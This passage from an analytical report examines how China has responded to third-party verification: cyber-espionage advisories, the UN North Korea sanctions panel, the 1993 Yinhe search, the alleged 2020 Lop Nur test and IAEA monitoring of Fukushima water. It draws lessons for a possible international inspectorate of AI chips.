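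So Beijing officially treated the Dutch report as Dutch, and the phrase "bloc confrontation" was the only hint of anything else. The two answers allow a rare comparison of how the same spokesman replied to the same kind of accusation from two accusers, but they show little about what Chinese officials believed. States accused of spying deny it whoever accuses them, and China had a reason to be gentle with The Hague, which had partly revoked ASML's export licence only weeks before and could have gone further. Wang may also have had no record of Dutch cyberattacks to cite in response.

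China's other replies to the Dutch services are similar. In April 2023, after the general intelligence service, the AIVD, called China the biggest threat to Dutch economic security, the embassy told the Global Times that the accusations were "not true and not fair" and that the world didn't need a "cold war mentality". According to NL Times' *China asks Netherlands to stop "cold war" fear mongering with "Chinese threat"*, the foreign ministry used the same phrase and condemned criticism from the G7 countries. In April 2026 the embassy described a new AIVD report as "filled with inaccuracies and baseless accusations", according to MLex's *China slams Dutch security report as baseless, rejects espionage claims* (2026). The embassy doesn't seem to have specified the inaccuracies anywhere prominent. An inspectorate could reasonably ask for a list of them, which experts could then examine.

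Commentators linked a Dutch accusation to Washington when it concerned chips. In May 2025 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that Chinese cyber-espionage was intensifying and that the Dutch semiconductor industry was a target. Global Times' *Experts blast Dutch accusation of Chinese chip espionage as 'baseless'* (2025) quotes Ma Jihua, who had earlier tied Japan's chip controls to the American crackdown, as saying that the minister's remarks mirrored the US position. Another commentator, Xiang Ligang, argued that nobody could steal the secrets of lithography through simple hacking because companies guard them too closely. Unlike Ma, Xiang addresses the facts, but his argument is weak because a thief can benefit from stealing only part of the technology.

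Neither man speaks for the government. But an inspectorate would handle chip evidence all the time, so it should expect a Dutch report to get this treatment more often than the mild response of February 2024.

### The Salt Typhoon advisory

In late 2024 it became public that a group of hackers, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large American telephone companies. On 27 August 2025 the United States and twelve other countries issued a joint advisory that linked the activity to the Chinese state and named three Chinese technology companies as suppliers to China's military and intelligence services. The two Dutch intelligence services, Japan's police agency and Japan's national cybersecurity office signed it.

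Beijing regards such advisories as political. It explained this view most fully in May 2023, after an earlier advisory in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand accused a group called Volt Typhoon of hiding in American infrastructure. The foreign ministry called the evidence incomplete and said the five countries' simultaneous publication proved that Washington was running a disinformation campaign. In 2024 Chinese cybersecurity agencies published reports arguing that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented its link to China to get money and surveillance powers from Congress.

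The accusation of bad faith is hard to test, but the complaint about simultaneous publication has some merit. A joint advisory is one text with many signatures, so an outsider can't tell whether Japan contributed evidence, checked someone else's or signed out of solidarity. Countries that doubted the American case could also have declined to sign without voicing their doubts. France and South Korea didn't sign, and outsiders can't tell whether Washington asked them to.

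The next day, the Dutch services published a more useful statement of their own, saying they could confirm part of the American findings from their own intelligence. They added that the hackers had also targeted smaller Dutch internet and hosting providers and had got into their routers, but apparently no further. A partial confirmation is more credible than a complete one, because a service that was only passing on the American text would have had no reason to confirm only part of it.

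The statement is also less likely to repeat someone else's claim because it contains facts of its own. ASML's log had the same advantage over a bare Dutch government statement in the earlier example. The one-page statement from The Hague could well be stronger evidence than twelve extra signatures on a joint text.

China's position on the advisories suggests that an inspectorate should have each supplier send in its records separately, before seeing anyone else's. Any agreement between the records would then be harder to dismiss. A joint announcement would let Beijing repeat the objection it made in 2023.

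### Two bodies that watched North Korea

China was the accused in the hacking cases, so the North Korea sanctions cases better show how it treats the institution that issues a finding. The main suspect there was North Korea, although Chinese companies and ports often came up.

The UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts in 2009 to monitor the sanctions on North Korea. By the end it had eight members: one from each of the Council's five permanent members, one each from Japan and South Korea, and one from another country. They worked from satellite images, shipping data and tips from governments, many of them American allies. The Panel usually wrote to a government before naming its companies or ships, and often included the reply in its report.

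China held up publication of the Panel's 2010 report for months. In 2011 the Chinese expert reportedly refused to sign a report that mentioned missile technology passing between North Korea and Iran through a third country, and Beijing blocked its release. Diplomats identified the third country as China. Yet China voted every year until 2023 to renew the Panel's mandate, although its veto alone would have ended the Panel. Panel reports in those years described North Korean coal arriving in Chinese waters and North Korean agents doing business in Chinese cities.

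China has held up a finding based on evidence that it couldn't easily dismiss. The UN Security Council had limited North Korea to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year. In 2018, and again in 2019 with the support of more than twenty countries, the United States asked the Council's sanctions committee to find that North Korea had exceeded the limit, citing images of tankers at sea and in port. China and Russia put the requests on hold and asked for more information. The committee worked by consensus, so it made no finding.

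The request for more information may have been a delaying tactic, but there was a real gap in the evidence. A picture of a tanker at a North Korean dock doesn't show how much fuel it carried, and the Panel itself gave separate totals for tankers that were a third full, half full and 90 percent full. An inspectorate would have the same problem if it used a list of the lithography machines in a Chinese plant to calculate how many AI chips the plant had made.

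Russia ended the Panel in March 2024 by vetoing its renewal. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, after supporting a Russian proposal to put a time limit on the sanctions themselves. Russia had an obvious motive, because the Panel had been investigating its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine.

That October, eleven countries announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Five of them had experts on the Panel, so much of the evidence probably comes from the same governments as before. The team has no UN mandate, and China has no seat on it and cannot see its drafts. Its second report, in October 2025, described North Korean computer workers operating from China and Chinese brokers laundering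 stolen cryptocurrency.

As far as the public record shows, Beijing hasn't cooperated with the team or treated its reports as more than the opinion of the countries behind it. The white paper came out a month after the team's second report. It doesn't mention the team, but its objection to replacing the UN platform plainly covers the team.

Largely the same governments were behind both bodies, so China probably treated them differently more because of the UN mandate and the Chinese seat than because of who supplied the facts. That is good news for an inspectorate that would use Dutch and Japanese data. But the comparison is imperfect, because by 2024 China's relations with Washington were worse than when the Panel began, and Beijing had little reason to defend or recreate a body that Russia, North Korea's other great-power partner, had just helped to abolish.

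The seat gave China a stake in the Panel's work, but it also had a drawback for the other members, because China could use it to delay or bury a report that embarrassed it. An AI inspectorate could offer China a seat among the analysts without a veto over publication, but judging by this record, Beijing would try to get the veto too.

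## What happened when third parties checked US accusations against China?

The Panel of Experts mainly judged North Korea, but outsiders have also examined American accusations against China itself. In 1993, Saudi officials searched a Chinese ship for chemical-weapon ingredients and found none. In 2026, the organisation that monitors nuclear tests had sensor data for the day Washington said China had secretly tested a weapon, but the data couldn't show whether a test took place.

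### The Yinhe

In the summer of 1993, US officials said that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Thiodiglycol can be used to make mustard gas and thionyl chloride to make nerve gas, but both also have ordinary industrial uses.

Washington complained to Beijing directly. According to one account published by ADST (2018), an American association that records diplomats' memories, the Chinese replied that the Americans were mistaken, agreed to check, and then gave the same answer. The Americans weren't persuaded, because customs officials in Singapore had given them a manifest that placed the container on the ship. If that account is right, the accusation rested partly on a third country's commercial record, as many of an AI inspectorate's accusations would. A manifest lists what a shipper declared, so this one could have been issued without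 anyone in Singapore opening the container.

The Yinhe then spent 24 days in international waters while American warships and aircraft followed it. Chinese accounts say Washington had pressed the Gulf states to refuse the ship a berth. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reports that US diplomats spent days trying to persuade several of those states to let it dock for a search. Both accounts could be true if they describe different weeks.

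Chinese President Jiang Zemin told members of the US Congress that the ship carried no banned ingredients, and China offered to have the cargo examined in Dubai, The Independent reported at the time. *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that by late August the three governments were close to agreeing on a different plan, in which the ship would dock at the Saudi port of Dammam and Saudi officials would direct a search for the two named chemicals.

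Saudi Arabia was a close American partner that had hosted US forces in the Gulf War two years earlier. As a rival of Iran, it had no reason to cover up a shipment of poison-gas ingredients to Tehran. But it had also bought Chinese missiles in the 1980s and opened diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1990. China therefore accepted inspectors from a US partner, on terms that limited what they would look for and put someone other than the Americans in charge.

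Accounts differ on who carried out the search. The US State Department said that Saudi officials led it. A Los Angeles Times editorial (1993) said that Chinese and Saudi inspectors went through the containers while Americans observed. The Chinese government said that Chinese and Saudi officials did the search with American experts behind them. Americans were present in all three accounts, so the US couldn't later claim that it hadn't been able to see the search. China's representative at Dammam was Sha Zukang, later its ambassador at the test-ban talks.

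In early September the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the search had cleared the ship. Its statement covered all the cargo loaded in China, including containers bound for Iran that had come through Hong Kong. The Los Angeles Times (1993) noted that it was unclear whether the inspectors had yet checked all 600 containers on board. On 4 September the State Department admitted in writing that the inspection of the 600 containers had found no evidence of the chemicals.

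The next day China demanded a public apology and compensation for its losses, and called the United States a "self-styled world cop", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Washington called the affair "unfortunate" but did not apologise or pay. Some American officials suggested that China had unloaded the chemicals at an earlier port or dumped them at sea. A commentary in the South China Morning Post replied that they had no evidence and that US satellites and warships had watched the ship all the way. That surveillance makes dumping at sea unlikely, but it may not have covered every earlier port.

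The American information may have been right when it was first collected. Hua Di, a former senior engineer in China's missile programme, said in 1994 that, according to his sources in China, the chemicals were on the ship's original loading list but Chinese customs had prohibited their export. The Stanford News Service published his account, in which Beijing learned of the planned shipment by intercepting an American agent's report to Washington. His sources are anonymous and nobody seems to have confirmed the story. If true, it would explain how both governments could have been sincere and why Sha was so firmly against human intelligence in 1996.

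An inspectorate could easily make the same mistake with chip records. An order can stay in a supplier's system after the customer cancels it, and a licence application shows only that someone wanted a machine. ASML's installation and repair records are therefore safer evidence than its order book.

The search of the Yinhe settled only whether two chemicals were on that ship. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Sanctions Against Chinese & Hong Kong Individuals and Firms* (1997) reports that in May 1997 the United States sanctioned five Chinese individuals, two Chinese companies and a Hong Kong company for knowingly helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. The sanctions suggest that the wider American suspicion had some basis, though they don't make the Yinhe accusation any truer.

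People in China have remembered the case for much longer than people in the United States have. Chinese writers still cite it as an example of American bullying based on bad intelligence. Many also say it is one reason China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, because, according to Chinese accounts, the ship lost its GPS signal during the stand-off. The case matters to an inspectorate because a false accusation gave Beijing an argument it could use for decades against unrelated accusations.

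### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the closest existing thing to a shared evidence system for arms control. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material. Of the four kinds of evidence, only radioactive material can show directly that an explosion was nuclear.

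The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which makes them available to every state that has signed the treaty, so Chinese seismologists can work from the same recordings as American ones. The organisation doesn't decide who has broken the ban. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) explains that, under the treaty's protocol, the member states make the final judgement on whether an event was an explosion.

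China also helps to run the network by hosting seismic stations, a national data centre and a radionuclide laboratory, which the CTBTO described when its head visited. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that a 2020 US State Department report accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

In Vienna, software looks for moments when a station's signal rises above the background noise, then for a single source that would explain the detections at several stations. Analysts review the result and issue a bulletin. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that around Lop Nur, China's old nuclear test site, the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Many smaller events appear in the recordings but not in the bulletin.

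### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty. In earlier reports, the US had only expressed concern.

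The head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis hadn't changed that finding. He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details in a talk in Washington. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. He argued that it couldn't have been an earthquake or a mining blast, and that there was very little chance it was anything but "a singular explosion". Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* identifies the station as PS23, part of the CTBTO's network.

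In a second statement, on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on the day in question. It said both were far below the 500-tonne level, and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone".

Osugi is unsure why Floyd mentioned the two events only in the second statement, and suggests that the Americans may have been in touch with the organisation in between. The statements are compatible, because the first denied only that there was an event that looked like a nuclear test. A signal of magnitude 2.75 has about one-eighteenth the amplitude of one of magnitude 4, so it would probably not have appeared in the bulletin. Once the analysts had an exact time, they could go back to the raw recordings. An inspectorate with years of supplier records on file could use a tip in roughly the same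 way.

### What independent analysts concluded

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, examined the signal and published its findings on 19 February. It estimated the size of the events at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. Only the station in Kazakhstan had picked them up, so nobody could locate them precisely. The coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site.

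An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which usually produces strong shear waves as well. NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But the relative strength of the two waves from an earthquake varies with direction, so a single station can record the same pattern from a natural event. NORSAR concluded that it could "not confirm or refute" the allegation.

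The American case depends on decoupling, because a blast of 3 to 15 tonnes is far smaller than the tests of hundreds of tons that DiNanno described. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt once reduced a test's apparent size by a factor of 70, the largest reduction on record. Its estimate for hard rock, where China carried out its tests at Lop Nur, was a factor of 20 to 40. The table multiplies NORSAR's range and the American estimate of 10 tonnes by these factors.

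| Apparent size | Actual size if in a rock cavity | Actual size if in a salt cavity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 tonnes | 60 to 120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200 to 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 300 to 600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

So the signal is about the right size for a hidden test of a few hundred tonnes, but also for a small earthquake or an industrial blast, which makes the allegation hard to check. A well-hidden test would leave almost nothing to find, so the lack of evidence counts only weakly against the allegation.

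Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June by comparing each new signal with recordings of 76 known events in the region, a method that can detect much weaker events. He found 30 events across more than half a million square kilometres, 12 of them on 22 June. Most happened during ordinary working hours and at places with a history of activity, and he attributed the majority to open-pit mining and other industry. He didn't identify a test. However, he took the date from news reports that gave no time, so he doesn't discuss the signal at 9:18. Nobody had yet reviewed his computer-generated list by hand.

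If American analysts learned the date from another source and then found a signal near Lop Nur at the right time, the match would be some evidence for the accusation, because by his count such events are too uncommon for a coincidence to be likely. If they chose the date because of the signal, the timing adds no evidence. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). American officials later refused to show their evidence about an EUV machine in China in much the same way.

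Other experts disagreed about how seriously to take this. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, told NPR (2026) before Yeaw's talk that he had found no sign in public seismic data of an explosion near the test site. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports no sign of a test in satellite images from that day, but calls the public evidence inconclusive. The nuclear expert Tong Zhao told NPR that he took the claim seriously because secret intelligence might support it and the site had been very active for years.

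The German institute SWP came closest to the American view. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) argues that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the blast, and that the pair fits neither an earthquake nor an ordinary mining explosion. In that case, both signals should have come from the same spot. The 60-kilometre gap between them doesn't disprove the argument, because a location based on one station can be badly wrong. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive, but it still treats as established that the events were explosions beneath the test site, while NORSAR and the CTBTO left both their cause and their exact location open.

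Seismologists can more easily tell an earthquake from a nuclear test when the event is larger. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake occurred close to the test site, and *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its recordings were more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of China's past nuclear tests. The 2020 signal was too faint for most stations to record.

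### How China used the organisation's statement

On 11 February the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. This motive was easy to allege because Donald Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would start testing again, and DiNanno had mentioned this in his speech just before accusing China. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated the charge after Yeaw's talk, calling the US accusation "political manipulation".

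Floyd's first statement was useful to the foreign ministry when it cited the network's findings that month, because a reader could easily take it to mean that China was innocent. His second statement was much less useful to Beijing. Neither cleared China, because Floyd said in both that the network couldn't reliably detect explosions below 500 tonnes.

The evidence that Yeaw cited largely met the terms Sha had set in 1996. It was technical, it came from a station in the CTBTO's own network, and Chinese experts could download the same recording. But Beijing's public replies were mainly about American motives. Because the data was shared, nobody claimed that the recording was forged or selectively leaked. Experts still argued over what it meant, and politicians on both sides could go on saying what they had said before.

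China has earthquake stations much nearer to Lop Nur than the one in Kazakhstan, and their recordings from that afternoon might distinguish an earthquake from a blast. Releasing them would be a much smaller concession than letting foreigners into the test site, but Beijing doesn't appear to have done so. SWP counts China's lack of a convincing explanation against it, and adds that China and Russia both declined the Biden administration's invitation to visit the American test site in Nevada. But a government may not want to set a precedent of releasing data whenever Washington accuses it, especially if Washington keeps part of its own evidence secret.

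### Developments since February 2026

The treaty has procedures for a dispute like this one. States can ask each other for clarification, request an inspection near the source of the signal, and announce large conventional explosions in advance. These procedures apply only once the treaty is in force, which would take nine more ratifications.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September that American officials had instead been holding confidential talks with China about its nuclear arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). According to a second-hand account in Williams (2026), *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, the talks took place on the sidelines of other meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and Washington asked China to answer the accusations. China's reply isn't public.

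On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled nuclear tests. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* reports that the data will go into American detection models. If Washington later used those models to reinterpret the 2020 signal, China would have reason to ask for the experiment's data, and a neutral seismologist would need it too.

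It also emerged in July that China had been holding Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who develops methods for detecting nuclear tests. Police detained him at an airport in November 2024 after he visited his parents in Beijing, and prosecutors charged him with espionage in May 2025. Reuters' *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* quotes his wife as saying that officials had interrogated him more than 100 times about his work on North Korean tests. A group that advises the family suspects a connection with the alleged test of 2020 but has no proof, and China detained him more than a year before DiNanno's speech. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry denies the detention is wrongful.

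Whatever the reason, the arrest will discourage the experts that independent checking depends on. Chen's research had used data from stations in China, and his wife says he worked openly with Chinese colleagues. After Hua Di, the source of the story about the Yinhe's loading list, returned to China, the authorities arrested him too, in 1998, on charges of leaking state secrets. An analyst working for an AI inspectorate would want legal immunity before travelling to a Chinese chip plant.

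### How much the two cases can show

The Yinhe search showed that a specific claim was false, while the seismic data did not prove that the alleged test took place. In 1993 China offered a physical search, which took place, whereas in 2026 it quoted a body that had already commented.

China's 1993 offer to allow a search was evidence that the ship was clean. Suppose a government would make such an offer 60 percent of the time if its ship was clean and 10 percent of the time if it was carrying the chemicals. An observer who had put the chance of finding the chemicals at 80 percent should then have lowered it to 40 percent on hearing of the offer, before anyone opened a container. American officials apparently gave the offer little weight, perhaps because they suspected China would have the cargo moved before the search.

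Refusing access to a nuclear test site is weak evidence of guilt, because nearly every state would keep foreigners out of one. If an innocent government would refuse 95 percent of the time and a guilty one 99 percent of the time, a refusal raises a 50 percent suspicion of guilt only to 51 percent. A chip plant probably falls between a cargo ship and a test site. It contains trade secrets and sometimes military work, but foreign engineers already go in to repair the machines. Refusing to let inspectors count those machines would therefore look more suspicious than a refusal at Lop Nur.

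Neither case shows how Beijing would react if a neutral body confirmed an American accusation. In 1993 the finding fully favoured China, and in 2026 the organisation's caution was enough for Beijing's purposes. Beijing would have behaved the same way in both cases if it welcomed neutral checks only when it expected a favourable result. Closer precedents for an adverse finding come from public health and trade.

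In April 2003 experts from the World Health Organization visited military hospitals in Beijing and said publicly that the city had far more cases of SARS, a deadly new respiratory disease, than it was reporting. A Chinese doctor had already told foreign journalists the same. Within days the government raised its count of cases in the city from 37 to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. The government accepted that it had given false numbers, but it could blame officials below the top leadership, and the growing epidemic would soon have exposed the figures anyway.

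China has also complied with trade rulings. In 2014 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against its export quotas on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, in a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan. China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015. Much the same governments would supply an AI inspectorate. But the quotas were published policy, so nobody had to prove that they existed, and China only had to accept the WTO's reading of trade law.

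China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea, and when an international tribunal ruled in 2016, China called the award null and void. It had accepted the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure when it joined in 2001 and had let the health experts into its hospitals, but it always maintained that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The subject also mattered, because the dispute involved territory and military bases. A finding about a hidden AI cluster would involve national security too, so China's prior consent to the procedure would matter a great deal but might still not be enough.

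## Did the IAEA make Japan's Fukushima data acceptable to China?

China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration, but since 2024 its scientists have worked within an international procedure for checking Japan's data on the water it is releasing into the Pacific from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant. The plant's operator measured the water, the IAEA checked the measurements, and China didn't believe them. This is the closest case to an inspectorate passing a US ally's records to Beijing.

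Japan was assuring China that Japan's own conduct was harmless, much as a supplier might assure China that the United States was keeping an AI agreement. The case is therefore better evidence of how Beijing treats reports of no wrongdoing than of how it would treat an accusation.

### The water and its tritium

An earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Water that touched the damaged fuel has since filled about a thousand tanks there. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), filters it through a system called ALPS. Okamoto (2024), in *Japan-China agreement on ALPS treated water*, puts the total at 1.3 million tonnes and says the filters remove almost everything radioactive except tritium. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water itself, so filters can't catch it. TEPCO dilutes the water with seawater and releases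 it in batches about a kilometre offshore. The releases should take about 30 years.

The 25th batch, in October 2026, was 7,800 tonnes of wastewater containing about 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium, according to People's Daily's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). That is about 180,000 becquerels per litre before dilution. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

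| Tritium | Becquerels per litre |
| --- | --- |
| Water in the tanks, October 2026 batch (calculated) | about 180,000 |
| Japan's legal limit for discharged water | 60,000 |
| World Health Organization guideline for drinking water | 10,000 |
| TEPCO's own ceiling after dilution | 1,500 |
| Seawater 3 km from the plant, October 2024, Chinese laboratory's result | 0.24 |
| The same seawater, reference value from all the laboratories | 0.154 |

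TEPCO has to dilute such a batch at least 120 times to stay under its own limit. If all eight releases planned for this financial year contained as much tritium, they would total about 11 trillion becquerels, half the yearly cap of 22 trillion. So the danger to health is very small if the figures are right and the filters work, but in 2023 China disputed both.

### What China objected to in 2023

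The IAEA began its review in 2021 at Japan's request. The review included an inter-laboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure portions of the same sample and a coordinator compares their results. The IAEA's *First Interlaboratory Comparison on the Determination of Radionuclides in ALPS Treated Water* (2023) describes how TEPCO stirred a group of ten tanks for 14 days in March 2022 so that every sample would contain the same mixture. IAEA staff watched workers take the samples and seal the bottles with tamper-proof tape. TEPCO, three IAEA laboratories and national laboratories in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States then tested the water for the 30 radioactive substances on TEPCO's list and for dozens of others. The IAEA concluded that TEPCO's measurements were accurate and that no laboratory had found significant levels of any other radioactive substance.

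No Chinese laboratory took part. On 4 July 2023 the IAEA published its full report, which found Japan's discharge plan consistent with international safety standards and its radiological effect on people and the environment negligible. Two days later Deng Ge, secretary general of the China Atomic Energy Authority, raised four objections, which China Daily's *IAEA's report on Japan's nuke water discharge 'has partiality'* (2023) reports in full. He said Japan had not justified choosing the sea over other options, and had not shown that the filters would work for decades, that its data were authentic, or that the discharge was harmless.

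Only the third objection was strictly about the data. Deng said that the IAEA had reviewed information "provided unilaterally by Japan" and compared results for a few samples that Japan had collected by itself. "Unilaterally" was an exaggeration, given the IAEA observers and the sealed bottles. But he was right that the sampling was limited. The ten tanks hold about 10,000 tonnes, less than 1 percent of the water. Such a comparison also tests the laboratories, not the choice of sample, so if TEPCO had offered unusually clean tanks, every laboratory would have agreed on a misleading answer.

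Deng also relied on Japanese data. He said that by Japan's own figures over 70 percent of the treated water didn't meet the standards and needed further treatment. Citing this figure was consistent with doubting the authenticity of the operator's data, because the figure went against Japan's interest.

Liu Senlin, of the China Institute of Atomic Energy, sat on the IAEA's task force, which had eleven outside experts from countries including China, Russia, South Korea and the United States. He told Global Times' *Insiders, FM disappointed over hastily released IAEA report, Japan's irresponsibility* (2023) that the agency had consulted the experts too little and had relied mainly on Japanese information. Liu also said the IAEA never discussed its revisions with the experts, Victoria Bela reports in the South China Morning Post. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that no expert had raised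 concerns with him directly and that the report was "scientifically impeccable", according to The Fiji Times.

Both men could be telling the truth, since an expert can feel ignored without complaining to the director general. In the published accounts, Liu criticised the procedure but didn't identify a wrong number. He also works for a state institute and spoke through state media on the same day as Deng, so his view adds little independent evidence to Deng's. His complaint still carried some weight with outsiders because he had taken part. The IAEA had issued its conclusions under its director general's name, so nobody could cite a text that Liu had signed.

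State media then attacked the agency as well. China Daily repeated South Korean reports, based on unidentified sources, that Japan had given the IAEA more than a million euros to settle differences with the outside experts. An inspectorate that passes on a finding Beijing dislikes should expect the same treatment.

In these statements Beijing treated Japan as a party with an interest in the outcome, never as a front for Washington. It could easily have made that accusation, because one of the laboratories was Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons. Deng instead asked for a long-term monitoring system that included laboratories from Japan's neighbours. South Korea was already taking part, so in practice he was mostly asking for Chinese laboratories to be included.

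### The ban and the September 2024 understanding

Japan started the release on 24 August 2023, and China suspended all imports of Japanese seafood the same day. The stated purpose in FAOLEX's *Announcement No. 103 of 2023 of the General Administration of Customs* (2023) was to prevent radioactive contamination of food. The customs authority cited China's food safety law and the WTO agreement on health measures, which allows provisional restrictions when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A government that uses this provision must seek more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

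The ban was expensive for Japan. According to *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024*, China was the largest buyer of Japanese marine products in 2022, at ¥87.1 billion. In 2024 it bought only ¥6.1 billion, all non-food goods such as pearls and ornamental carp.

A Chinese laboratory joined the IAEA's marine sampling in October 2023, before any political deal. By November 2024 the Consulate-General of Japan in Hong Kong (2024) was listing a Chinese laboratory among those already involved in monitoring. The earlier work covered the sea and its fish, and it did not lead Beijing to change its policy.

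On 20 September 2024 the two governments announced a compromise. *Shared Recognition between Japan and China* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024) records that Japan welcomed extra monitoring within the IAEA's framework "at the important stages" of the discharge, and would ensure that China and other interested countries could take part and sample independently. After that sampling, China would begin to adjust its ban "based on scientific evidence" and steadily restore imports that met its standards.

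The Chinese version, in China Daily's *China, Japan ink deal on ocean discharge of Fukushima nuke water* (2024), makes the same promises in slightly different words. It uses "nuclear-contaminated water" where Japan's version uses "treated water", and it has participants carrying out "independent sampling and monitoring" where Japan's mentions only sampling. Each government could present its own text at home. Beijing had demanded that Japan let China take samples. Under the compromise, Chinese scientists came as members of an IAEA mission, so Japan could admit them without granting China a right to inspect.

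### What the Chinese laboratory measured

The first joint sampling took place on 15 October 2024, from a boat about 3 kilometres from the plant. IAEA's *"Additional Measures" for Independent Sampling and Analysis* (2025) describes the method. The crew filled a 400-litre container with seawater, and every laboratory's samples came from its valves. Visiting experts could fill their own bottles, and Japanese contractors filled the rest. The order of filling, the valve and the recipient were recorded for each bottle, so that anyone could trace an odd result to its source.

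China's Third Institute of Oceanography, in Xiamen, measured the water alongside laboratories in Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Monaco, where the IAEA has its own. Each laboratory sent the IAEA one figure per substance with an estimate of its uncertainty. The IAEA combined the figures into a reference value, then scored each laboratory by dividing its difference from that value by the uncertainty of the difference. It flagged any score above 3 or below -3 as a real disagreement.

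| Thousandths of a becquerel per litre | China's result | Range of the other laboratories | Reference value | China's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tritium | 240 | 111 to 226 | 154 | 2.6 |
| Strontium-90 | 0.84 | 0.56 to 1.25 | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Caesium-137 | 13.8 | 9.7 to 11.1 | 10.9 | 3.7 |

China's tritium result was the highest, though within the accepted range. Its caesium result was 27 percent above the reference value and was the only result in the exercise to fail the test. The IAEA called the deviation modest, suggested that the laboratory investigate it, and remained confident in the laboratory's competence. South Korea's strontium result, with a score of −2.9, was almost low enough to fail.

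The amounts are tiny. Even the Chinese caesium figure is about 1/700 of the World Health Organization's guidance level for drinking water. But this outlier is useful evidence about the procedure, because the Chinese scientists evidently didn't adjust their figures to match the others, and the IAEA printed a result that a hostile government could have quoted.

After the IAEA published the report in May 2025, China could have quoted it to say that its own laboratory had found more radioactive caesium off Fukushima than anyone else. Instead, China said a month later that the monitoring had shown nothing abnormal.

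Seawater taken 3 kilometres away can't show whether TEPCO is honest about what is in its tanks, but later missions also sampled at the plant. In February 2025 Chinese, South Korean and Swiss scientists collected seawater themselves, and the mission also chose fish and took undiluted water from the plant. Further missions in April and June took both diluted and undiluted water. This answered much of Deng's complaint about who had collected the samples.

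### The reopening and the second ban

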